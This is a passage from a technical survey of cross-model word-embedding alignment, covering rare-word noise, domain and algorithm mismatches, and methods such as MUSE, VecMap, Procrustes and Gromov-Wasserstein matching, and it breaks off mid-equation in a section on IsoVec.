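Training a neural network is more complicated than averaging, and repeated uses of a word in one document are not independent. Bangachev and colleagues therefore rely on how well the straight lines fit, and describe the result as consistent with this kind of estimation error. The linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because overlap levels off near chance.

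Earlier research found similar instability in static embeddings. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) estimates the variance of each word's GloVe vector and shows that this variance falls smoothly as frequency rises. The vectors for "she" and "large" were more certain than those for "illumination" and "rigs". In 2020, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze showed that BERT-style networks also represent rare words poorly.

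An invented example shows how this noise affects translation. Suppose a perfect rotation connects models A and B, and both have learned the same attributes for "estoppel". Each model's vector is a shared signal of length 1 plus its own noise of length $e$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the translated vector and the correct target is about $1/(1+e^2)$. "Waiver" is a frequent word with almost no noise, and its signal has a cosine of 0.92 with that of "estoppel", so its cosine with the translated vector is about $0.92/\sqrt{1+e^2}$. The first row of the table assumes that "estoppel" is a common word, and each later row makes it rarer.

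| Frequency of "estoppel" | Noise $e$ | Cosine with "estoppel" in B | Cosine with "waiver" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.919 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.16 | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| 100 times rarer | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 times rarer | 1.58 | 0.286 | 0.492 |

When "estoppel" is 100 times rarer, the search returns "waiver", even with a perfect map. Noise in both models lowers the cosine with the correct word, but only A's noise lowers the cosine with "waiver". Errors should therefore tend towards frequent words with similar meanings, as when the German for "redistributions" was nearest to "reforms". A word like "tree" shares few attributes with "estoppel", so it remains a poor match.

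The example assumes that the two models' noise is independent, which would not hold for models trained on the same sentences, like the two Czech ones. When Bangachev and colleagues compared encoders with encoders, or language models with language models, they left out pairs from the same family because similar training data makes the noise highly correlated.

The encoders and language models may still share some noise. The F2LLM encoders have the same size, depth, width and number of training tokens as the corresponding Qwen3 models, which suggests that they were fine-tuned from those models. Shared noise would make the models agree better on rare words, so these pairs probably weaken the measured trend.

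### Other explanations for the trend

The study measures agreement between models but does not fit a translation between them. Agreement is related to translation because no rotation can match a word and all its neighbours exactly if the models give it different neighbours. But top-1 accuracy requires only that the translated vector lands closest to the correct word, so a word could be translated correctly even if the two models shared just four of its ten neighbours. Measuring the effect of word frequency on translation would require fitting a map and testing it on words of different frequencies.

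Rare and common words also differ in ways other than frequency. Rare words often consist of several tokens, and averaging those tokens' vectors could lower agreement even if the model had learned the word well. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with only words that are a single token in every model, and the trend persisted. It also persisted when they compared only words of one type, such as nouns, so the higher agreement on common words does not come only from grammatical words such as "the" and "of".

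They did not control for polysemy or concreteness. Common words tend to have more meanings, and the vector for a word given without a sentence has to represent several of them at once. This would probably make common words harder to match, so polysemy may make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is. The effect of concreteness is harder to predict.

The test itself may also contribute, because it draws each word's neighbours from a group of 500 words with similar frequencies. The most common words include many that are closely related, such as numbers and days of the week. A group of 500 rare words is a small sample of a much larger vocabulary, and might contain "estoppel" but no other legal term. The ten nearest neighbours of "estoppel" would then be only loosely related to it, and small differences in similarity would determine which words made the list. The list could differ between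 models even if their vectors had little noise. Using the same comparison words for every frequency would avoid this problem.

The frequencies are approximate because they come from wordfreq, not from the models' training data. A legal term, for example, could be much more common in one model's training text than in general English. Such errors would usually make a real relation between frequency and agreement look weaker.

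### Centring and more training data

Some of the disagreement between models comes from bias, part of which is easy to remove. Bangachev and colleagues averaged a model's vectors for a dataset, subtracted this average from each vector and scaled the results back to length 1. On three collections of captioned images, this increased agreement for nearly all pairs of models and all measures. They caution that more complex biases may remain.

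Researchers can apply the same step to both sets of vectors before fitting a translation. But it subtracts the same vector from every word's vector, so it cannot remove the noise specific to "estoppel".

More training data should reduce noise. The researchers compared 435 pairs of models, including image models, on the same collections to see which properties of models go with higher agreement. Agreement increased with the amount of text used to train whichever model in the pair had less. This fits the theory, because the noisier model limits how well the two can agree. However, pairs of more recent models also agreed more, and recent models tend to have more training data, so the comparison can't show that more data caused the higher agreement.

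According to the formula, more text reduces the noise of rare and common words by the same factor. If a model's training text grows 100-fold with the same mix of words, the noise of every word falls by a factor of ten. Each word is then as noisy as a word 100 times more frequent was before, so the problem moves to rarer words. If each token were a word, a word that occurs once per 100 million would occur about 600 times in 60 billion tokens and 360,000 times in 36 trillion.

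Tests of small language models suggest that the number of times a word occurs in the training text isn't all that matters. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 16 models trained on either 10 or 100 million words. One task swaps two words of similar frequency between sentences, so that, for example, a boat sleeps on the mat and a cat sails on the sea. A model answers correctly if it gives the original sentence a higher probability. Accuracy was lower for rare words than for frequent ones, by about 32 percentage points with the smaller training text and 29 with the larger one.

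Even among words that occurred equally often in training, models trained on more text did better, although they were no larger. A likely reason is that they had better representations of the surrounding words and so learned more from each example. If so, $\sigma$ also falls as the training text grows, and embeddings of rare words may improve faster than the square-root rule predicts. Algayres and colleagues also found that architectures differed more in their accuracy on rare words than on common ones. Rarity may therefore increase the effect of bias as well as noise.

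### Larger models

Bangachev and colleagues found that, within a model family, agreement typically depended more strongly on word frequency for the larger model. They suggest that larger models have less bias, so noise accounts for more of the remaining disagreement. The stronger dependence could also come from agreement improving faster on common words than on rare ones, so it does not show that larger models agree less about rare words. The largest model they tested has 4 billion parameters, and they note that leading models now have more than a trillion.

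Research on factual knowledge gives some evidence that larger models need fewer examples. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They used the map to edit the subject's vector and counted how often this changed the answer as intended. The success rate correlated strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together in the training text ($r = 0.82$).

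Success averaged above 90% once the pairs in a relation occurred together about 4,450 times for OLMo-1B, 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and 1,100 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The two larger models needed fewer examples, which would fit a frequency effect that moves to rarer words as models grow. But three models are too few to establish this, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-J also had different training data. They studied facts within single models, so the thresholds can't be applied directly to translating word vectors.

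They found that OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, even though stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in its training text. Edits based on the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can evidently give correct answers about rare items without representing them in the simple form it uses for common ones. Likewise, an agent in the contract example could define "estoppel" correctly and still have a vector for it that translates badly.

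## Parliamentary, encyclopaedic and medical training text

More training text reduces the noise in a rare word's vector, but it may not help if two models learn from text about different subjects. "Administration" could appear thousands of times in both parliamentary debates and medical documents and still have different neighbours in models trained on each, because politicians use the word for a government and doctors use it for giving a patient medicine. Søgaard and colleagues tested how well translation without seed pairs works when the models' training texts differ in domain, or kind of text.

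### The experiment with three corpora

Researchers took English, Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian text from EuroParl (the proceedings of the European Parliament), Wikipedia and EMEA (documents from the European Medicines Agency). EMEA was the smallest, so they cut every corpus to its size, 1.1 million sentences. They trained fastText vectors on each corpus and used MUSE to map English to each of the other languages for all nine combinations of sources. The test words came from the standard MUSE dictionaries.

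English–Spanish translation worked well in the three combinations where the training text for both languages came from the same source. In the six mixed combinations, accuracy was close to zero. Finnish and Hungarian did poorly even with matching sources, so a mismatch could lower their accuracy only slightly. The evidence about domain therefore comes from English–Spanish alone.

The matched combinations were also unusually favourable. EuroParl and EMEA are collections of translated documents, and Søgaard and colleagues describe Wikipedia as nearly parallel across languages. The English and Spanish vectors may therefore have come from largely the same documents. Two companies' models would be less closely matched, even if both companies worked in the same industry.

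### How a change of domain moves words

A static vector summarises the contexts in which a word occurs, so a word's vector changes between domains when people use the word differently in them. The invented example below gives the percentage of each word's occurrences in the only two kinds of context it includes, government and medicine. Each pair of percentages defines a direction on a plot with the government share on one axis and the medical share on the other. Both models use the same axes, so any change in direction comes from the training text.

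| Word | Parliamentary text (government / medicine) | Medical text (government / medicine) | Angle in parliamentary text | Angle in medical text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| government | 98 / 2 | 95 / 5 | 1° | 3° | 2° |
| injection | 5 / 95 | 2 / 98 | 87° | 89° | 2° |
| treatment | 60 / 40 | 10 / 90 | 34° | 84° | 50° |
| administration | 90 / 10 | 5 / 95 | 6° | 87° | 81° |

With "government" and "injection" as seed pairs, the Procrustes method finds a rotation of 2 degrees, which fits both words. But this rotation puts "administration" at 8 degrees, which is 79 degrees from its position in the medical model and only 5 degrees from "government". If all four words are seed pairs, the best rotation is about 33 degrees, which leaves every word at least 17 degrees from its target. A rotation turns all words by the same angle, so it can't undo changes of 2, 50 and 81 degrees at once.

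In the formula Bangachev and colleagues use, this is a difference in the weights a model gives to a word's attributes, not noise. Doubling both corpora would not change the percentages in the table. The mismatch is also informative here, because the two models learned different uses of "administration".

Displaced words alone would not reduce accuracy to almost zero, because many words appear in roughly the same contexts in both domains. The unsupervised method also has trouble because MUSE looks for a rotation that makes one cloud of vectors overlap the other, and the two domains contain different words. For example, medical text has a large group of drug names with no counterpart in parliamentary debates. The rotation that gives the best overlap may therefore match few words correctly, in which case the refinement step starts from a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

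### Identically spelled words as seed pairs

Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled the same in both vocabularies as seed pairs, then ran the usual Procrustes refinement. This simple remedy needs no dictionary and gave decent accuracy in many of the combinations of domains and languages.

It also helped between languages when both models used Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 28.0% for English–Finnish and from 0.1% to 43.0% for English–Greek. English–Spanish, which already worked, gained less than one point. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 24.4% for Estonian–Finnish.

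Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues repeated the domain experiment with VecMap, a more reliable unsupervised method, in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019). VecMap lists each word's similarities to all the other words in its own language, sorts the list and pairs words across the two languages whose lists are alike. For example, the German *zwei* (two) should be about as similar to *drei* (three) and *Katze* (cat) as "two" is to "three" and "cat". VecMap still succeeded only for English–Spanish with matching domains. The same procedure gave good results in every combination when it started from 500 seed pairs or from words spelled the same in both languages.

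A usable rotation therefore exists even between parliamentary and medical text, but the unsupervised methods fail to find it. The same study compared 210 pairings of 15 languages. The unsupervised method scored near zero on 87 of them, while using 500 or 1,000 seed pairs avoided this in every case. However, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), who compared training corpora and amounts of supervision in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, doubt that a little supervision always produces good embeddings.

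The scores for identical words may also be somewhat too high. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) notes that many pairs in the MUSE dictionaries consist of the same word in both languages, and such a pair can be both a seed and a test item. Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that using these words as seeds automatically gives high accuracy on them. Without seeds, English–Spanish accuracy was lower for words whose translation has the same spelling (45.9%) than for other words (62.4%). Both figures are well below the overall accuracy of about 82%, so they probably come from a different set of test words or a different run.

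Two English models share most of their vocabulary, so the companies in the contract example would have thousands of identically spelled seed pairs and could avoid the complete failure that Søgaard and colleagues found. But they could not assume that the two words in every pair mean the same thing, and a test on common words could give a high average score even if "administration" was still mapped next to "government".

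### Corpus size and language

Cutting the corpora to 1.1 million sentences lowered English–Spanish accuracy from 81.19% to 46.52%, a drop of roughly 35 percentage points, even when both corpora came from Wikipedia. (The paper's main results table gives 81.89% for the full corpora.) The full Spanish corpus has about 16 million sentences. A mismatch in domain eliminated nearly all the remaining accuracy.

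Søgaard and colleagues replaced the Finnish Wikipedia corpus, which has only 12 million words, with a web corpus of 1.7 billion words, close in size to the English Wikipedia, but accuracy was still 0%. They conclude that a shortage of text can't explain the failure, and point instead to grammar. The method seemed to work poorly when it paired English with languages, such as Finnish and Estonian, that inflect their words but do not mark grammatical relations mainly on the dependent words in a phrase, such as a verb's object. However, the new test paired Finnish web pages with an English encyclopaedia, so it added a difference in domain as well as more text.

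Two spaces can have something in common even when translation accuracy is zero. With different random starting values, about one run in ten for Finnish, Estonian and Greek did as well as English–Turkish, which reached 32.7%. Reducing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised English–Finnish accuracy to 15.3%, though it lowered English–Spanish accuracy to 50.3%.

The same three researchers later gave more weight to training. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) argue that two spaces fit poorly mostly because of too little text or too little training, and only partly because the languages differ. They used seed pairs throughout, so they tested how well a map can fit, not whether an unsupervised method can find it. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so a correct first choice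 counts as 1 and a correct second choice as 0.5.

Their most direct evidence is a test within English, which mapped vectors trained on part of Wikipedia to vectors trained on all of it and checked whether each word mapped to itself. Frequent words reached a perfect score only when the smaller corpus had about 1 million sentences, and less frequent words needed about 5 million. Differences between languages cannot explain this result. The domain experiment used 1.1 million sentences per corpus, so its vectors would have been imperfect for less frequent words even within one language and one domain.

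To separate the effects of size, topic and grammar, they compared Spanish with languages from regions where people also speak Spanish. The table shows their results for Basque. In the third row, the Spanish and Basque samples cover the same Wikipedia subjects in similar proportions. For the last row, the researchers also reduced inflected words to their base forms.

| Training text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
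|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal size and matching topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Equal size, matching topics, base forms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap shrinks by more than half, from 0.291 to 0.129, but matching corpus size accounts for only 0.040 of the reduction. The largest reduction comes from using base forms, which lowers the Spanish score rather than raising the Basque one. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that training, rather than the language itself, explains Basque's lower score. The evidence is stronger for Quechua, which has a tiny Wikipedia. When Spanish was limited to a random sample of similar size, its score fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below Quechua's.

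Matching the topics changed the Basque gap by only 0.008. This is consistent with the earlier finding on domains, because all the text came from Wikipedia. Encyclopaedias in two languages may cover different subjects and still use a word like "administration" in similar ways.

### Word frequency and part of speech

Corpus size matters most for less frequent words. When Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard increased the amount of Spanish text, accuracy on words among the 5,000 most frequent in English stopped improving at 1 to 2 million sentences. For words ranked between 10,000 and 50,000, accuracy kept improving until about 10 million. Their test excluded names, which are over-represented in many other test sets.

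In 2018, Søgaard and colleagues found that word frequency mattered less for English–Spanish than for English–Hungarian. They also compared parts of speech. The table gives top-1 accuracy without seed pairs, in per cent.

| Part of speech | English–Spanish | English–Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 80.9 | 26.9 |
| Verb | 66.1 | 25.4 |
| Adjective | 85.5 | 53.3 |
| Adverb | 80.0 | 51.6 |
| Other | 73.0 | 53.4 |

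Verbs have the lowest accuracy in both pairs, which agrees with earlier research showing that static embeddings represent verbs less well. Hungarian nouns are nearly as difficult as verbs, probably because the nouns, like Finnish ones, take more than ten cases, so one English noun corresponds to many Hungarian forms. This difficulty would not arise between two English models. Contracts depend on verbs such as "terminate" and "indemnify", and the Spanish column suggests that these could be harder to translate even between languages that otherwise align well.

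### Measuring the difference in shape

Søgaard and colleagues wanted to predict whether two embedding spaces would align. They first checked nearest-neighbour graphs for exact isomorphism. Even the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations gave non-isomorphic graphs. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one gave isomorphic graphs.

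Exact isomorphism is a very strict test, since a single changed link is enough to fail it. They therefore defined a measure that can take intermediate values. For each graph, let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two words are linked, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that gives each word's number of links. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$, and its eigenvalues are a short list of numbers that depends on how the whole graph hangs together. The measure compares the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

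$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\lambda_{1i} - \lambda_{2i})^2$$

Here $\lambda_{1i}$ and $\lambda_{2i}$ are the $i$-th largest eigenvalues of the first and second graph. The number $k$ is how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to make up more than 90% of a graph's total, using whichever graph needs fewer.

Suppose three words are all linked to each other in model A, but one of those links is missing in model B. The eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0 in A, and 3, 1 and 0 in B. Both graphs need two eigenvalues to pass 90%, so $\Delta = (3-3)^2 + (3-1)^2 = 4$. Isomorphic graphs always have $\Delta = 0$, but some graphs with different shapes also have the same eigenvalues, so a low value does not prove that two spaces match.

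For each language pair, the researchers sampled ten graphs of ten words and compared them with the graphs of the translations.

| Language pair | $\Delta$ | Accuracy without seed pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1 |
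| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1 |

Søgaard and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.89 between $\Delta$ and accuracy, although the sign is actually negative because a larger $\Delta$ means less similar graphs. With only eight language pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its strength runs from about 0.50 to 0.98. All eight pairs used Wikipedia, so the result doesn't show that $\Delta$ can predict failures caused by a difference in domain.

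The relation was weaker in a much larger sample. In *The Secret is in the Spectra*, Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) tested the eigenvalue measure on 556 language pairs and several alignment methods, and found correlations between 0.33 and 0.53 in strength. They got better predictions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.76, by comparing the singular values of the two embedding matrices, which describe how far each cloud of vectors stretches in its main directions. A cloud's overall shape thus helps predict average accuracy, but neither measure can predict whether a particular word will translate correctly.

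### Mismatched domains with more text

The corpora in the 2018 experiment were small as well as mismatched, and the combination might have caused the failures. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, used much larger corpora, with 79 to 302 million words per language in the comparisons below. They learned vectors for words and short phrases, aligned them with VecMap without seed pairs, and built complete translation systems from the aligned vectors. The table gives the average accuracy of the dictionaries over ten or eleven runs and the BLEU score of the finished system from a single run. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

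| Training text | French–English accuracy (%) | French–English BLEU | Russian–English accuracy (%) | Russian–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same UN documents in both languages | 49.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 38.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| Web pages in both languages | 26.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| UN documents in one language, English web pages | 8.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

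French–English results were usable when both languages had UN documents or both had web pages, and collapsed only when one had UN documents and the other had web pages. Russian–English was less stable. With web pages in both languages, five of eleven runs had accuracy below 0.3%, while the other six reached about 21% or more. With mismatched text, no Russian–English run got above 0.1%. More text therefore didn't remove the effect of the mismatch. Two halves of the UN collection shared 54.1% of their English words, while UN documents and web pages shared 25.7%.

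The 8.0% average for French–English with mismatched text also combines two very different outcomes. Accuracy was below 0.1% in five of the ten runs and above 15% in the other five. Running VecMap again on the same vectors changed little, so the outcome depended on randomness in training the vectors. When Marchisio and colleagues built a system from a run with 17.1% accuracy, it scored 17.4 BLEU instead of 3.9. The successful runs were still less than half as accurate as the runs with different UN documents, so the mismatch lowered accuracy even when VecMap found a reasonable map.

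The first two rows of the table are relevant to models trained within one industry. Training the French and English models on different UN documents instead of the same ones lowered dictionary accuracy by more than ten points, even though the documents were similar in style. The two Czech models that agreed almost perfectly on rare words were trained on identical text. The UN result suggests that they would agree less if they were trained on different documents from the same source.

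Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) reached a similar conclusion with neural translation systems in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* A domain mismatch severely reduced performance, and in all ten translation tasks, systems with 50,000 translated sentence pairs did better than the best unsupervised system.

### Medical, legal and financial vocabulary

Ding, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models*, tested English–Chinese word translation in three specialised fields. For each field, they used text from that field in both languages, with Wikipedia as general background. Without seed pairs, MUSE translated no English words correctly in any field. The table shows top-1 accuracy, in per cent, for VecMap with CSLS, using seed pairs from the general MUSE dictionary.

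| Field | English–Chinese, no seeds | English–Chinese, general seeds | Chinese–English, no seeds | Chinese–English, general seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 27.5 | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Law | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 11.1 |
| Finance | 30.5 | 19.9 | 23.6 | 13.1 |

On Wikipedia, VecMap without seeds reached 32.4% from English to Chinese and 41.9% from Chinese to English. Accuracy was lower on all the specialised text, and lowest on law. The general seed pairs lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Ding and colleagues suggest that a map fitted to general vocabulary suits specialised vocabulary badly, but they did not investigate this further. With plain cosine similarity instead of CSLS, the seeds lowered accuracy in only three of the six comparisons and improved it for law in both directions.

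Zhang and colleagues' method, which adjusts static vectors using contextual vectors from a pretrained multilingual network, raised English–Chinese accuracy for law from 13.3% to 28.7%. Ding and colleagues also replaced some words in the training sentences with their translations, which added about one more percentage point.

The low scores for law may partly reflect ordinary words rather than legal terms, because the researchers chose the test words by frequency. They took the correct answers from a vote among five online translation services, so if most of the services missed a word's legal sense, a correct legal translation would count as an error. The training texts also differed within a field. The Chinese medical text, for example, came from consultations about Covid-19, while the English text came from a general medical corpus, so the two models could learn a word like "administration"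 from quite different sentences.

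## Five training algorithms on the same English text

The English and Chinese medical texts differed in language as well as content, so a poor translation between them could have several causes. Hartmann and colleagues removed the difference in language by aligning English vectors with other English vectors. They found that training the two sets of vectors with different algorithms was enough to reduce an unsupervised method's accuracy from over 99% to zero.

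### The experiment

The researchers took two non-overlapping samples of English Wikipedia, each with more than 400 million tokens. They trained 300-dimensional static vectors with five algorithms:

- CBOW (continuous bag of words) is one of the two word2vec algorithms. It learns to predict a word from the words around it.
- Hyperwords-SGNS uses skip-gram, the other word2vec algorithm, which learns to predict the surrounding words from the word itself.
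- FastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences.
- GloVe fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other.
- Hyperwords-SVD makes a table of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, and compresses it with a singular value decomposition.

The researchers aligned the vectors with MUSE and tested the alignment on 1,500 words. Since both sets of vectors were English, the correct translation of each word was the word itself.

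Accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.7% when the same algorithm produced both sets of vectors, one from each sample. It was 0% for all ten pairs of different algorithms, even when both were run on the same sample. The correct word wasn't among the ten nearest candidates either.

Hartmann and colleagues then used 5,000 seed words and the Procrustes method to fit a map for each of the ten failed pairs. The table shows the resulting top-1 accuracy, in per cent.

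| | Hyperwords-SGNS | Hyperwords-SVD | CBOW | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperwords-SVD | 96.7 | | | |
| CBOW | 99.0 | 98.9 | | |
| GloVe | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.9 | |
| FastText | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

A good map therefore existed for every pair, but MUSE failed to find it. In the invented example of "administration", by contrast, no rotation fitted all the words. Seed pairs can help a method find a good map only if the two spaces arrange the words similarly.

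### Searching for a rotation and a matching

Without seed pairs, a method has to work out which words correspond as well as how to rotate the space. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which puts model B's words in a new order, the problem is

$$\min_{W,\,P} \|WX - YP\|_F .$$

If the word pairing $P$ is known, the Procrustes formula gives the rotation $W$ exactly. If $W$ is known, standard algorithms can find the best $P$ in time that grows with the cube of the number of words. When both are unknown, a method can alternate between the two steps, but a wrong rotation produces wrong pairs, and those pairs can lead back to the same wrong rotation.

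*Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with random vectors. Its model produces B's vectors by rotating and reordering A's, then adding noise of size $\sigma$ to each coordinate. A's coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. With many dimensions and far more words than dimensions, the best-fitting combination of $W$ and $P$ recovers almost all the pairs as long as $\sigma$ tends to zero, however slowly. But there is no known fast way to compute that combination in general.

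The guarantee that Even and colleagues proved for one round of a practical algorithm requires the noise $\sigma$ to be below $n^{-c}$, where $n$ is the number of words and $c$ is a constant they do not specify. If $c$ were 1, the noise for 10,000 words would have to be below 0.0001. Practical algorithms may still succeed at higher noise, but the result shows that the data can contain enough information to identify the right map without any guarantee that a method will find it.

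### Why MUSE might miss the map

MUSE improves its rotation in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local optimum, a rotation that no small step improves even though a better one exists. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that different algorithms produce such different geometries that the search has many local optima and reaches the right rotation only from a very small range of starting points.

Their evidence comes partly from MUSE's discriminator. When both sets of embeddings were trained with the same algorithm, the discriminator's error rose as the rotation improved and fell as the discriminator adapted. With different algorithms, the error dropped quickly, and changes to the rotation never raised it again.

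CBOW and FastText vectors point in roughly the same direction as their average, while those of GloVe and the two Hyperwords algorithms spread out more evenly. MUSE starts by leaving A's vectors where they are, so the discriminator might separate two distant sets of vectors before the rotation improves. Rotation can't entirely remove this difference in spread, because it doesn't change the length of a set's average vector.

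To test this explanation, the researchers scaled the vectors to length 1, centred them, or did both, but accuracy stayed at 0%. They also varied the settings of one algorithm, FastText, but this did not easily reproduce the failure. In what they call a challenge paper, they suggest local optima as a plausible explanation, largely because they had ruled out these alternatives.

Another possibility is that MUSE's objective rewards the wrong rotation. *On a Novel Application of Wasserstein-Procrustes for Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Learning* (Ramírez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two words in two dimensions. The words' vectors are 90 degrees apart in A and 180 degrees apart in B. The best Procrustes rotation puts each of A's vectors 45 degrees from its target, but a good discriminator can then tell whether each of the four vectors came from A or B. If the rotation places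 one of A's vectors exactly on one of B's, the discriminator can't tell those two apart, and its accuracy falls to about 75%. MUSE's objective would reward this rotation more, although it leaves the other word 90 degrees from its target.

Starting MUSE from the Procrustes rotation would help show whether the search or the objective caused the original failure. If MUSE stayed at that rotation, the cause would be the search, and if it moved to a worse one, the cause would be the objective. Hartmann and colleagues do not report such a run.

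### Skip-gram and CBOW between English and Spanish

Søgaard and colleagues found the same failure between languages. They used the fastText software to train English vectors with skip-gram and Spanish vectors with either skip-gram or CBOW. For Spanish, they also varied the window, which is the number of neighbouring words that count as context, and the lengths of the letter sequences. The table shows accuracy without seed pairs, in per cent.

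| Spanish settings | Spanish skip-gram | Spanish CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 81.89 | 0.00 |
| Larger window | 81.28 | 0.07 |
| Different letter sequences | 80.74 | 0.00 |
| Both changes | 80.15 | 0.13 |

Changing the settings lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while changing the algorithm eliminated nearly all of it. The CBOW vectors themselves were sound, agreeing with human ratings on a Spanish word-similarity test about as well as the skip-gram vectors did (a correlation of about 0.7).

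### Unsupervised methods that succeed across algorithms

In *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) aligned skip-gram with CBOW without seed pairs. They trained pairs of English models on news text and aligned the first 10,000 words. Their method alternates between matching small batches of words and adjusting the rotation. They compared a random starting rotation with one found by solving an easier version of the problem.

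The easier version allows fractional matches, so "estoppel" in A could be half matched to "estoppel" in B and half to "waiver". Let $K_X$ and $K_Y$ be the tables of similarities between all pairs of words within each model. The method first finds the fractional matching $P$ that minimises

$$\|K_XP - PK_Y\|_F^2 .$$

This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. The problem also doesn't depend on how either space is oriented. The method then fits a rotation to the fractional matches and uses it as the starting point. The table gives accuracy for words ranked between 5,000 and 10,000, and the remaining distance between the two sets of vectors after the best rotation.

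| Difference between the two models | Remaining distance | Random start (%) | Convex start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 6.1 | 70 | 100 |
| Separate samples of text | 7.9 | 62 | 100 |
| Window of 2 or 10 words | 11.2 | 39 | 98.7 |
| Skip-gram or CBOW | 16.0 | 59 | 98.5 |

In the skip-gram and CBOW case, the fractional matching alone translated no words correctly, but it provided a starting point from which the method reached 98.5% accuracy. So unsupervised alignment can work between embeddings trained with different algorithms, though it depends heavily on the starting point. However, Grave and colleagues used the same software package and text for both algorithms, and they did not test GloVe or Hyperwords-SVD.

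High accuracy doesn't require close agreement between the vectors. Judging by the remaining distances, the skip-gram and CBOW vectors fitted each other much less well than two skip-gram runs did, although differences in vector length may explain some of the gap. Almost every word was still nearest to its counterpart. A correct match for "estoppel" would therefore not be enough to show the companies with the contract that both models represent its meaning in the same way.

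Ramírez and colleagues repeated these experiments with another method that alternates between matching words and rotating the vectors. It aligned all of the 10,000 most frequent words across skip-gram and CBOW without seed pairs. But it started with the vectors unrotated, at a distance of 12.45 from the correct rotation. This gave it an advantage over starting from a random rotation, which would be about $\sqrt{2 \times 100} \approx 14.14$ away in 100 dimensions, fastText's default.

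When the two skip-gram models were trained on separate halves of the corpus, the starting distance was 14.11, no better than random, and accuracy was 0%. MUSE had handled this kind of difference almost perfectly in tests by Hartmann and colleagues, though with more text. When Ramírez and colleagues supplied the correct matches for 5% of the words, their method reached 100% accuracy.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids the rotation at first by comparing distances within each space. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, look for a matching in which pairs of words that are close in A correspond to pairs that are equally close in B. If $C_{ik}$ is the similarity between words $i$ and $k$ in A, $C'_{jl}$ is the similarity between words $j$ and $l$ in B, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the strength of the match between $i$ and $j$, the method minimises

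$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} \tfrac{1}{2}(C_{ik} - C'_{jl})^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\Gamma_{kl} .$$

The search is steadier than MUSE's because each step lowers this quantity, and accuracy tends to improve as it falls. The problem isn't convex, so the search can still end in a poor local optimum. On one English–Finnish test, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 18.3% when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put the two tables of similarities on the same scale. MUSE scored 1.6% on that test and VecMap 33.5%. The researchers did not test vectors from different algorithms, which might also need rescaling.

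### Training vectors to be alignable

Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, tested VecMap across two implementations of skip-gram, their own and the official word2vec release. This is a much smaller difference than the one between GloVe and CBOW. They then tried changing the training itself, so that the source vectors would have a shape similar to the English ones. The training minimises

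$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{skip-gram}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}},$$

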